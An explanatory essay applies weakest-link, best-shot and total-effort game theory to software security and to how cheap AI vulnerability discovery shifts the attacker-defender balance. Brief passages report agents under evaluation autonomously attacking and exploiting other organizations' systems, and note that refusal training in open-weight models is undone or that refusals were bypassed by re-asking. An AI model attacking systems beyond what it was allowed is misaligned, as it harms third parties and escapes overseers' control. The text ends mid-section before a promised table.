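# Weakest-Link, Best-Shot and Total-Effort Security: How AI Shifts the Balance Between Software Attackers and Defenders

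## What the three rules are and what AI has changed

Most software combines the work of many developers. A hospital's booking system may run on a commercial database, an open-source web server and a few hundred small libraries, each with its own developers, and the hospital's own staff install the updates or put them off. Whether an intruder gets in depends on what all these people do or fail to do. Economists classify such situations using three rules for how the parties' efforts combine. Under the *weakest-link* rule, shared security equals the lowest effort that any party makes. Under the *best-shot* rule, it equals the highest. Under the *total-effort* rule, also called summation, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

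The choice of rule matters more now that AI models can find software flaws cheaply for both attackers and defenders, because the rule helps determine which side gains. Suppose half the vendors behind a shared system use AI to double the care they take, and the other half carry on as before. The system gets safer under total effort but not under the weakest-link rule, because the careless half still set the level of security and attackers now have a better tool for finding their mistakes.

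### The wall around the city

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer systems that many people maintain, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' combined effort, the rule is total effort. If the wall's height varies and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot.

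A small example shows how the rules differ. Three builders put in 2, 5 and 9 units of work, so security is 2 under weakest link, 9 under best shot and 16 under total effort. If the builder who did the most adds three units, security rises to 12 under best shot and 19 under total effort, but stays at 2 under weakest link. If the builder who did the least adds those three units instead, security rises to 5 under weakest link and 19 under total effort, but stays at 9 under best shot.

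Varian recounts that the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the rules in 1983 for public goods in general, meaning goods such as flood protection that people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay. The phrase "weakest link" comes from Hirshleifer's example of people building dikes around a circular island, where, as Kovenock and Roberson retell it, the lowest dike determines how well the whole island is protected. Hirshleifer asked how much people would contribute voluntarily if each could free ride, or enjoy protection that others pay for, and the answer turned out to depend on the rule. Varian later worked out the equations for computer systems.

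### What attack and defense cost

The *offense-defense balance* is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker, relative to what the attacker spends. Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that the balance differs between pairs of attackers and defenders, depending on what each wants and what technology each has. The balance between a bank and a criminal gang therefore differs from that between a plugin developer and a teenager hacking out of boredom, and AI could shift the two in different directions.

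The traditional view is that attackers have the advantage, since a defender must protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. Kovenock and Roberson quote the Irish Republican Army's statement after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984: "We only have to be lucky once." They read it as describing a weakest-link network from the government's side.

*Why Information Security is Hard* gives the example of a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Testing therefore finds about one bug per thousand hours, so a spare-time attacker who tests for a thousand hours a year can expect to find about one. The defender has the source code and dozens of specialists and will find far more, but this helps against the attacker only if the defender also finds the attacker's bug. AI multiplies the hours of testing on both sides, and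 we can't determine from this example alone whom that favors.

Withers suspected that it might favor attackers, partly because of price. If the most capable models are expensive to run, a defender cannot afford to use them on every part of a large system, while an attacker can pick one part and spend freely on it. Prices have fallen since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in July 2026 that on tasks both models solved every time, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The worry about price therefore fades within months for any fixed level of ability, but it still applies to what only the newest and most expensive models can do, which was Withers's concern.

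The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, because many of the same abilities serve both. It does identify one asymmetry, which is that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and have no standard way to check an AI tool's quality, while attackers can use a tool that often fails.

The balance is a ratio, so it would not change if AI cut every cost on both sides by the same factor. It can shift if a cost falls for only one side, or if only one side has to do a particular job. Finding these differences requires breaking the work into steps.

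### The life of a flaw

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys what AI systems have done in vulnerability research and describes the usual sequence from discovering a flaw to fixing it. Someone discovers a flaw, and someone confirms that it is real, normally by producing an input or procedure that triggers it, which may be a working exploit. The finder reports it to the maintainer, the person or team in charge of the code. The maintainer separates the report from false alarms, writes and tests a fix, and releases it. Finally, the people who run the software install the fix. By custom, the finder keeps the details private for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to give the maintainer time to fix the flaw.

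An attacker who finds the flaw independently can stop after the second step. Several groups of defenders share the work of reporting the flaw, fixing it, and releasing and installing the fix.

A recent case shows how little time and expertise the first two steps can now take. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter at the trade publication CyberScoop with no coding experience, describes trying to find one with AI. Otto asked a free AI model where a beginner should look, and it suggested plugins for WordPress, the website software, especially those that handle files. Otto chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor on more than 40,000 sites, and followed the model's directions without at first knowing what the code terms meant. In six hours, using two free models, Otto found, tested and reported a real flaw that could let an attacker trick a logged-in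 administrator's browser into changing the site. A third party validated the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. A developer then had to repair the plugin, and tens of thousands of site owners had to update it.

This is one anecdote, about a plugin that Otto chose because experts had not already searched it thoroughly. Still, it fits the argument of *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of a company's network in which flaws keep appearing and join a queue for staff who can fix only a limited number at a time. When discovery is slow, finding more flaws helps, because the staff fix them before anyone attacks. Once reports arrive faster than the staff can close them, the queue grows, the staff get worse at sorting them, and further discovery adds to the backlog, so a defender who is very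 good at finding flaws can gain little from it. The model includes no measurements of real companies, but the mechanism is hard to argue with.

### Different steps, different rules

Varian remarked that many systems mix the three rules. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore matched rules to kinds of work. They gave the example of a medieval city. If the city is besieged and each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If champions settle the dispute by single combat, it depends on the best knight, and in a war of attrition it depends on everybody's effort. In software, they argued, writing a correct program may follow the weakest-link rule, since one careless programmer can introduce the flaw. Testing may follow the total-effort rule, since every tester's hours add to the chance of catching it.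 They advised software companies to hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers.

The same approach works for each stage in the life of a flaw. Discovery looks like best shot when one capable searcher reports a flaw and every user benefits, but if different searchers find different flaws, their efforts add up, as in total effort. A fix needs only one competent author, but a maintainer must also accept it, so a neglected component can hold back everything built from it. Each operator then installs the fix separately, and whether one unpatched machine endangers the rest depends on how they connect. If an attacker can choose among targets, a party's safety may also depend on how its security compares with its neighbors'.

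The claim that AI makes flaws easy to find is about only one step. How that affects security depends on which of the three rules governs the step and how many flaws the later steps can handle.

### What AI can do as of late 2026

By October 2025, AI agents had found, confirmed and patched real flaws in real software without human help. That is the central finding of Lbath and colleagues, who drew on a collection of more than 50,000 sources and rated systems on a scale modeled on the levels of driving automation. An agent counts as working unaided if it completes the task on a given target with nobody stepping in, and if most of its results hold up when the maintainer or an independent reviewer checks them. (A human who checks the results afterwards does not lower the rating.)

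AI has improved more slowly at patching flaws than at finding them. Around June 2025, bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports, judged 72% of 886 closed reports from an agent called XBOW to be genuine. By October, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in spring 2026. The model found flaws in code that experts and automated tools had examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for partners, reached expert reliability around September 2026, and 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back.

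The evidence that AI can carry out attacks is just as direct. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked other organizations' systems without human direction, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in them over days to weeks. Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, and the evaluator METR each independently confirmed the attacks.

These percentages measure how many of the reported flaws are real. Nobody knows how many flaws an agent misses in real software. A high percentage helps an attacker, who needs only one real flaw and wastes less time on false reports. But a defender who wants to close every entry point needs to know what flaws remain, and the percentages don't measure that.

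Early access to the best model seems to have helped defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that had none. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others, though total CVE records also more than doubled that year. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

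### How fast the ability spreads

That advantage lasts only as long as others lack comparable models. Open-weight models are the main concern because anyone can download and run them without the developer's controls. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor its use and ban abusers, but it can do neither for downloaded copies. Users can also often undo the training that taught the model to refuse. AISI's testers dealt with occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro by asking again a few times.

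Lbath and colleagues dated the first documented use of each ability on real software, and where no such use existed they fell back on inference or a benchmark:

| Task, and how often the results hold up | First unaided agent | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws, mostly correct | June 2025 | April 2026 | 9.9 |
| Finding and confirming flaws, as reliable as an expert | August 2025 | October 2026 | 13.7 |
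| Writing fixes, mostly correct | October 2025 | August 2026 (inferred) | 9.5 |
| Checking fixes, mostly correct | October 2025 | October 2026 (benchmark only) | 11.8 |

The lag for discovery and confirmation is about 10 to 14 months. These figures are upper bounds, because a date counts only once somebody has built a working system around a model, run it on real code and published the outcome, and criminals rarely publish.

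Evaluators who compare test scores find shorter lags. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks covering skills such as reverse engineering and exploitation. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they cover only a few networks, none with active defenders.

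Other evaluators report similar lags. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability in June 2026 to that of a closed model from February, a lag of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for its successor, GLM-5.3, and Lbath and colleagues estimate about 8 months from twelve security benchmarks. A range of 4 to 8 months is a safer planning assumption for defenders because it does not depend on attackers announcing what they have done.

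AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lbath and colleagues report that when Anthropic later compared the two models on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. The two releases were four months apart, or about 120 days. A maintainer who receives a report on the first day of such a gap commonly has 90 days to release a fix, and users can install it only after its release.

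## How each rule turns private effort into shared security

A cheaper tool makes shared software safer only if someone has a reason to use it. Vendors can free ride on one another's work, so whether they have a reason to use the tool depends on each vendor's benefits and costs as well as on the rule.

### What a party gains and pays

Varian describes the choice with a few quantities. A party gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort x. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the lowest or the highest of the parties' efforts, depending on the rule. On average, a party ends up with

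v × P(F) − c × x.

More effort always makes the system more reliable, but each additional unit helps less than the one before. A party therefore adds effort until the benefit of another unit no longer exceeds its cost.

A convenient formula for calculating P is P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). With no effort the system always fails, and each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. One unit leaves a 37% chance of failure, two units leave 14% and three leave 5%. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), a study of incentives to invest in security, also combines exponential risk with a constant cost per unit of effort.

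Suppose a large vendor gains 10 if the system works, a small vendor gains 4, and a unit of effort costs either of them 1. If the large vendor acted alone, then after x units of effort, a little more would bring in 10 × e^(−x) per unit. It would stop when that fell to the cost of 1, at x = ln 10, or about 2.30 units, and the system would work 90% of the time. The small vendor alone would stop at ln 4, or about 1.39 units, and the system would work 75% of the time.

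With this formula, a party acting alone always stops adding effort when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v, the inverse of its *benefit-cost ratio*, v/c. The large vendor has a ratio of 10 and accepts a one-in-ten chance of failure, while the small vendor has a ratio of 4 and accepts one in four. Most of the results below depend on whose ratio applies.

### Total effort: one vendor pays for everyone

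Under the total-effort rule, the large vendor adds effort until the two vendors' sum reaches 2.30, while the small vendor stops at 1.39. If the small vendor starts by doing 1.39 units, the large vendor adds 0.92. The sum is now higher than the small vendor would work to reach, so it cuts back, and the large vendor makes up the difference. This continues until the large vendor does all 2.30 units and the small vendor does nothing.

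No other pair of efforts is an equilibrium. Varian's general result is that reliability depends on the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio, and all the others free ride on that party. In the example, reliability is 0.90. The small vendor receives a benefit worth 3.6 without contributing any effort, and the large vendor's net benefit is 6.7.

The social optimum counts both vendors' gains, which total 14 if the system works, so effort should continue until 14 × e^(−F) = 1. This gives 2.64 units of effort and a reliability of 0.93. Under this rule, the equilibrium always falls short of the optimum because the vendor doing the work ignores the other's gain. The shortfall is small here because that vendor already receives most of the benefit. The two vendors' combined net gain is 10.30 instead of 10.36.

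The wrong party can also end up doing the work. The party with the lowest cost should do it, but in equilibrium the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does. Suppose a new tool halves the small vendor's cost to 0.5. Its ratio rises to 8, which is still below the large vendor's 10, so the large vendor continues to do all the work at twice the cost. The small vendor takes over only when its cost drops below 0.4.

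### Weakest link: the least motivated vendor sets the level

Under the weakest-link rule, a vendor adds nothing to reliability by exerting more effort than the other, so each matches the other up to the level it would choose on its own. The small vendor will not go past 1.39 units, so the large vendor stops there too, and reliability is 0.75. The party with the *lowest* benefit-cost ratio now determines the result. Neither vendor free rides in the usual sense, because a vendor that reduces its effort lowers its own protection as well as the other's.

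That 0.75 is the best case. Any equal pair of efforts between 0 and 1.39 is also an equilibrium, including the one where both vendors do nothing, since neither gains by changing its effort alone. Both prefer the equilibrium with the highest effort, and Varian takes it as the likely outcome. However, *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) notes that experiments have not supported this way of choosing among equilibria.

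Each unit of security takes one unit of work from each vendor, or two in total. At the social optimum, effort therefore continues until 14 × e^(−x) = 2, which gives 1.95 units each and a reliability of 0.86. This is lower than the 0.93 under total effort, where a unit of security takes only one unit of work from either vendor.

Moving from the best equilibrium to this optimum would raise the vendors' combined net gain by 0.38, about six times as much as the same move under total effort. But the large vendor would gain 0.51 while the small one would lose 0.13, so the small vendor has no reason to agree unless the large one compensates it. The large vendor could cover that loss and still come out ahead.

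### Best shot is not quite total effort

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort. In his account, only the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio contributes. In the example, the large vendor contributes 2.30 units of effort and reliability is 0.90. This is an equilibrium, but there is a second one.

Suppose the small vendor does its 1.39 units and the large vendor does nothing, so reliability is 0.75. Under total effort, the large vendor would add 0.92 units to raise reliability to 0.90, because the improvement is worth 1.5 to it. Under best shot, adding 0.92 units would have no effect, because only the highest single effort counts. The large vendor would have to do all 2.30 units itself to reach 0.90, which is more than the 1.5 it would gain. The small vendor can't stop either, because the system would fail without its work. The more motivated vendor therefore free rides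 on the less motivated one, and keeps 7.5 instead of the 6.7 it would have if it did the work itself.

If finding flaws follows the best-shot rule, a well-funded company could leave the search to a small team and accept a worse search.

Cornes and Hartley give the general condition for such equilibria. Each party has a threshold, the level of protection from others at which it would be equally happy to free ride or to do the whole job itself. A party can be the sole contributor in an equilibrium if what it provides alone meets everyone else's threshold. In the vendor example, either vendor can be the sole contributor. The small vendor alone provides a reliability of 0.75, above the large vendor's threshold of 0.67, and the large vendor alone provides 0.90, above the small vendor's threshold of 0.40. If the parties are very unequal, there may be only one equilibrium. In Cornes and Hartley's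 example of two people with the same tastes but different incomes, either can be the sole contributor unless one earns more than twice as much as the other.

Having two equilibria also raises the question of who goes first. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies identical parties that all choose at once and can also buy *self-insurance*, such as backups, to limit the damage from an attack. When protection is worth buying under best shot, these parties never settle on a choice. They all protect, stop when they see the others protecting, and then start again. *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) lets the parties differ and finds that the cycle can end with one party protecting and the rest free riding, for instance if that party has unusually large losses or very low costs.

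### What happens as more vendors join

Suppose a third vendor joins, a hobbyist who gains 2 if the system works and pays 1 per unit of effort. Under total effort, nothing changes because the large vendor still does the work and the hobbyist free-rides. Under weakest link, reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.50. If the newcomer instead gains 20, reliability rises to 0.95 under total effort and stays at 0.75 under weakest link.

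A larger, varied group is more likely to include both somebody very motivated and somebody barely motivated. Varian shows this for parties that gain equally from the system but have different costs. As their number grows, the lowest cost tends to fall and the highest tends to rise, so systems become more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link. In the example, if even one vendor gained no more than the cost of its first unit of effort, it would do nothing, and under the weakest-link rule the system would always fail.

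If all the vendors are copies of the large one, reliability under total effort stays at 0.90 however many there are, because newcomers add nothing to the total effort. They still benefit from the system, so the optimum rises, reaching 0.99 with ten vendors. Under weakest link, the best equilibrium and the optimum are both 0.90 for any number of vendors, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.86 in the two-vendor example comes entirely from the difference between the vendors.

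These results assume, among other things, that efforts add up without limit, which may not hold for software. *Secure or Insure?* instead makes protection depend on the *average* effort, which suits an attacker who wants to take over most of a network's machines one by one. Each party then gets back only a fraction of what its effort is worth, and the fraction shrinks as the group grows. If we replace the sum in the example with an average, reliability is 0.80 with two large vendors and 0.50 with five, and with ten nobody makes any effort. The sum seems right when everybody tests the same code. If each new vendor also brings new code that somebody has to test, the average is more accurate, and adding vendors lowers reliability.

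The weakest-link rule relies on a risky assumption that each party can count on all the others. Grossklags and colleagues point out that in a large group, even a small doubt about each member is enough to make protection collapse. If each of 300 component developers has an independent 1% chance of neglecting the work, the chance that all of them do it is only about 5%. Self-insurance, such as keeping backups, makes this worse. When the parties differ, Grossklags and colleagues find that one party for whom backups are cheaper than protection is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone protects.

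### A tenfold cut in the cost of effort

In the model, AI lowers c, the cost of a unit of effort. Suppose c falls from 1 to 0.1. The tenfold drop is only an illustration. AISI's comparison showed that model prices can fall further than that within months, but vendors also pay staff, whose wages do not fall with model prices.

The table gives reliability in equilibrium, with the social optimum in brackets. The weakest-link figures are for the best equilibrium.

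| Who gets the cheaper tool | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vendor | 0.900 (0.929) | 0.750 (0.857) | 0.900 or 0.750 (0.929) |
| Large vendor only | 0.990 (0.993) | 0.750 (0.921) | 0.990 (0.993) |
| Small vendor only | 0.975 (0.993) | 0.900 (0.921) | 0.975 or 0.900 (0.993) |
| Both vendors | 0.990 (0.993) | 0.975 (0.986) | 0.990 or 0.975 (0.993) |

If only the large vendor gets the tool, it doubles its effort under the total-effort rule to 4.61 units, and the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, even though its spending drops from 2.30 to 0.46. Under the weakest-link rule, it still does 1.39 units, because that is all the small vendor does. Its spending falls from 1.39 to 0.14, but the failure rate does not change.

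If only the small vendor gets the tool, weakest-link reliability rises to 0.90, and the large vendor becomes the limit. If only the large vendor gets it, reliability is 0.75. The weakest-link optimum is 0.921 in both cases because it depends only on the vendors' combined costs. Anyone with one tool to give away should give it to the small vendor under weakest link and to the large vendor under total effort.

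The small vendor might not want this cost reduction, though. Under total effort, its benefit-cost ratio rises to 40, so the large vendor stops working and relies on the small one. Reliability improves to 0.975, but the small vendor now pays for it, and its net gain is 3.53, slightly less than the 3.60 it had as a free rider. The large vendor's net gain rises from 6.70 to 9.75. The small vendor benefits only if its cost falls more than about twelvefold. A real company would probably not stop all its security work because a smaller partner bought a better scanner, but it would have an incentive to cut back.

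Under best shot, the large vendor's cheaper effort removes the equilibrium in which the small vendor works alone. Doing the whole job now costs the large vendor 0.46 and leaves it with 9.44, compared with 7.5 if it free rides on the small vendor. A much smaller cut in its cost per unit of effort, from 1 to about 0.68, would be enough to make it step in. If both vendors get the tool, the equilibrium comes back, because the small vendor now achieves 0.975 on its own and the large one again prefers to do nothing. This equilibrium is still the worse of the two, but only slightly.

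The worst entry in the table is the 0.75 under weakest link when only the large vendor has AI. It assumes that the large vendor cannot protect itself separately, but Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that this is rarely true. Brooks returns to the island protected by a dike, now a square shared by two residents, each with a coast two side-lengths long. A resident who distrusts the neighbor's dike can build a third stretch across the middle of the island and stay dry whatever the neighbor does. Brooks finds similar ways to protect oneself separately in other standard examples. A wartime convoy supposedly moved at the speed of its slowest ship, but the liner *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on its speed for protection from submarines.

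In software, the inner wall would be something like isolating the small vendor's component so that a flaw in it cannot reach the rest of the system. If, following the island's geometry, this raises the large vendor's cost per unit of effort by half, it isn't worth doing at the original prices, because the large vendor would keep 5.65 by isolating the component and 6.11 by relying on the small vendor. When AI cuts the large vendor's costs tenfold, isolation becomes the better choice, leaving it with 9.22 rather than 7.36. The large vendor then reaches a reliability of 0.985 while the small vendor's part of the system stays at 0.75, so in this version AI protects only the party that has it. This assumes that isolating components gets cheaper at the same rate as other security work, and some software is too entangled to isolate at any price.

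The table probably also overstates the gains because it leaves v unchanged. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether open scrutiny makes systems safer, suggests that people who report flaws may get less out of it as the backlog of unfixed ones grows, since each report is less likely to lead to a fix. Only the ratio v/c matters in the model, so if v halved while c fell tenfold, the effect would be the same as a fivefold cut in c alone. The table also holds the attacker's effort fixed, although AI makes effort easier for attackers too.

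### Rules in between

Few real systems follow any of the three rules exactly. In 1993 the economist Richard Cornes proposed intermediate versions, and Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, worked out small examples of two of them. The smallest effort matters most under a *weaker-link* rule, and the largest under a *better-shot* rule. In both cases other parties' efforts still add something, so one party's effort can partly replace another's. Arce and Sandler class protection against computer viruses on a network as weaker-link. Their better-shot example is the polio vaccine, because Salk's and Sabin's versions were both useful.

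In one weaker-link game, each of two parties can contribute zero, one or two units at a cost of 2 per unit. If one party contributes one unit and the other nothing, each receives a benefit of 3. If both contribute two units, each receives 8 and keeps 4 after costs. But either could then cut back to one unit and keep 4.5, so this outcome is not stable. In equilibrium, one party contributes one unit and keeps 1, while the other free rides and keeps 3, so both end up with less than if each had contributed two units.

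Arce and Sandler then halve one party's cost of effort. The equilibrium in which the high-cost party works alone disappears, much as an equilibrium disappeared under best shot when the large vendor's cost fell. The equilibrium in which the low-cost party works alone survives, and a new one appears in which the low-cost party contributes two units, the high-cost party contributes one, and each keeps 4.5. Lowering one party's cost can therefore lead the other to start working, whereas under total effort it led the other to stop, because under a weaker-link rule a unit of effort is worth more when the other party has also contributed.

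The larger study by Cornes and Hartley uses a formula that slides from one rule to another:

F = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, F is the sum of the efforts. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, F approaches the lower effort, and as ρ rises toward plus infinity, it approaches the higher one. On the weaker-link side, Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium instead of a whole range. For identical parties, they show that this equilibrium does not in general approach the best one in the range as the rule approaches pure weakest link, and that it gets worse as more parties join.

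The same happens with the two vendors. As the rule gets close to weakest link, reliability in the equilibrium where both work approaches 0.65, not 0.75. When their efforts are nearly equal, both limit F, so an extra unit of effort from either vendor raises F by only a fraction of a unit, and each stops early. The chance of failure approaches the sum of the two vendors' cost-benefit ratios, 0.10 + 0.25, whereas in the best equilibrium under exact weakest link it is only the larger ratio, 0.25. With identical large vendors, reliability is 0.80 for two and 0.50 for five. The earlier result that group size makes no difference under weakest link therefore depends on the rule being exact.

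If AI gives only the large vendor the tenfold cut, reliability near the weakest-link limit rises from 0.65 to 0.74, whereas under the exact rule it would not change. The large vendor pulls slightly ahead, so the small vendor becomes almost the only constraint and gets nearly the full return on its own effort. Giving the tool to the small vendor still raises reliability far more, to 0.875.

Better-shot rules typically have several equilibria, as best shot does. For the preferences that Cornes and Hartley analyze in detail, a rule close enough to best shot has the same equilibria as best shot, apart from borderline cases. Under rules somewhat further from best shot, several parties may share the work, but each such equilibrium has a counterpart in which fewer of them work and the group is better protected. A second contributor can help in Arce and Sandler's better-shot game, which has coarser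 choices. When one party contributes two units and the other none, the contributor's net gain is 3 and the free rider's is 7. If the free rider contributes one unit, its net gain stays at 7, because the extra benefit equals the cost, and the other party's rises to 5. A second AI search of the same code is similar if it finds flaws that the first missed.

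## One attacker against many entry points

In the models so far, a system's chance of failure depends only on its defenders. Real attackers also choose where to attack and how much effort to put in, so each side's best level of effort depends on what the other side does.

### Whose costs fall more

Varian sketches a contest between one defender and one attacker. The defender gains v at a cost of c per unit of effort, as before, while the attacker gains w if the system fails, at a cost of d per unit. Reliability depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side's effort has a maximum. The side with the lower cost-benefit ratio prevails. If c/v is lower than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If d/w is lower, the defender has to work at full capacity and the attacker makes just enough effort to keep it there.

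Suppose c/v is 0.1 and d/w is 0.2, so the defender prevails. If AI cuts both sides' costs tenfold, the ratios become 0.01 and 0.02 and the defender still prevails, which matches the earlier point that equal cuts leave the offense-defense balance unchanged. If only the attacker's costs fall tenfold, d/w drops to 0.02 and the attacker wins.

The derivation has a gap, though. Varian assumes that each extra unit of net effort adds less to reliability than the one before. An attacker reduces net effort, so each unit of attack does more damage than the last, and the attacker should attack with maximum effort or not at all. The moderate level of attack that Varian's equations give is therefore the attacker's worst choice.

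The gap affects the claim about equal cost cuts. Under the exponential formula from the previous section, a defender with a ratio of 0.1 does 2.30 units of effort if nobody attacks. Canceling out that effort would cost an attacker with a ratio of 0.5 about 1.15 times what a successful attack is worth, so it stays away. After a tenfold cost cut on both sides, the defender would do 4.61 units, but canceling those out would cost the attacker only 0.23 times what a successful attack is worth, so it now attacks.

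*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) uses a different contest, in which success depends on the ratio of the two efforts. In its simplest form, a component's probability of survival equals the defender's share of the total effort, which in equilibrium is (d/w) / (d/w + c/v). With the first pair of ratios, c/v = 0.1 and d/w = 0.2, the component survives 67% of the time. Cutting both sides' costs by the same factor does not change this. Cutting only the attacker's costs tenfold would lower it to 17%, and cutting only the defender's tenfold would raise it to 95%.

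Equal cuts therefore cancel out if the attacker needs to match a fixed proportion of the defender's effort, but they can favor the attacker if it only has to close a gap of fixed size. Searching the same code for flaws looks more like the proportional case, because doubling both sides' hours leaves each side's share of the searching unchanged.

### Defending every point and attacking one

Most software has many places to attack. In Colonel Blotto games, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two players divide limited budgets among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys these games and includes a security version in which the defender has to win at every entry point and the attacker at only one. This makes the system a weakest-link problem for the defender and a best-shot problem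 for the attacker.

With a defender's budget of X, an attacker's budget of Y and n entry points, the system holds in equilibrium with probability

1 − nY/(2X) if X ≥ nY, and X/(2nY) if X < nY.

If X is 10, Y is 1 and there are five entry points, the system holds with probability 0.75. The defender picks a random level of protection between 0 and 4 and applies it at all five points, which costs 10 on average. If the level were predictable, the attacker would use slightly more force. The attacker does nothing half the time and otherwise hits one random point with a random force between 0 and 4, so it spends 1 on average overall. The system holds whenever the attacker does nothing, and half the time when it strikes.

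With 20 entry points and the same budgets, the probability falls to 0.25. The attacker now attacks every time. The defender doesn't have enough budget to cover all 20 points well, so half the time it leaves everything open and saves its budget for the other half. This version of the game allows that because each side only has to match its budget on average. A real company might defend some products well and neglect others instead of switching its defenses on and off at random. To get back to 0.75, the defender needs a budget of 40, four times what it had with five entry points.

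In effect, the defender faces an opponent with n times the attacker's real budget. If AI makes each dollar ten times as effective for both sides, the balance between them stays the same. Removing half the entry points, for example by deleting unused features, helps the defender exactly as much as doubling its budget. AI can also add entry points by making it worthwhile to attack parts of a system that were previously too obscure, like the WordPress plugin described earlier.

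The attacker's tendency to concentrate on one target is fairly robust. Kovenock and Roberson (2018), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, find the same pattern when the defender has to hold several whole networks, and attackers in the laboratory contests of *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* also struck at most one target. The formula relies on stronger assumptions, such as that whichever side spends slightly more at a point always wins there.

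Hausken's contest relaxes that assumption, and the defender still does badly. Suppose a system needs both of its components to work, and the attacker's cost-benefit ratio is twice the defender's. Each component survives with probability 2/3, so the system survives 44% of the time. After costs, the defender's expected gain is 15% of what the system is worth to it, while the attacker's is 26% of what breaking the system is worth to the attacker. With a third component, the defender's expected gain falls to zero.

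In Hausken's model, the defender gives up beyond that point and the attacker spends almost nothing. This can't be stable, because a defender facing such a weak attack would start defending again. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) finds that the defender gives up without defending only some of the time, much like the defender with 20 entry points. The paper also finds that with many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if it has an advantage at each of them.

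### A chain of independent parts

A system that fails when any part fails can be much weaker than its weakest part. Suppose a product contains 200 components, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of giving an intruder a way in. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The minimum rule, the common idea that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, would put the risk at 0.1%.

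If half of the 200 developers use AI to cut their component's risk tenfold, security under the minimum rule again does not improve. In the independent chain, the risk falls from 18% to about 10%, because small risks roughly add up, so each developer's work reduces the total. If all 200 use AI, the risk falls to 2%. In this respect, the chain behaves more like total effort than weakest link.

This assumes that the risk to each component stays the same when others improve. That is reasonable for accidents, and perhaps for attackers who try whatever they come across. But an attacker who picks its target will shift its effort to the components that didn't improve, which Hausken calls the substitution effect. The defender can't do the same, because it needs every component. Substitution would therefore undo some of the improvement from 18% to 10%, and the more freely attackers can switch, the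 closer the system comes to the weakest-link rule.

### Waiting to be attacked

In the models so far, the defender knows how hard each point is to attack. Böhme and Moore (2010) drop this assumption in a model they call the *iterated weakest link*. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. The defender sees what happened and can block that attack before the next round. The attacker knows exactly what each attack costs. The defender knows what each defense costs but can only roughly estimate the attacker's costs, so it may block the wrong threats.

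In the numerical example, there are 25 threats, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000 and gains the attacker the same amount. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. If these estimates are exact, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks at the start. The next one would cost the attacker $26,000, which is more than it would gain. The table shows what happens as the estimates become less accurate.

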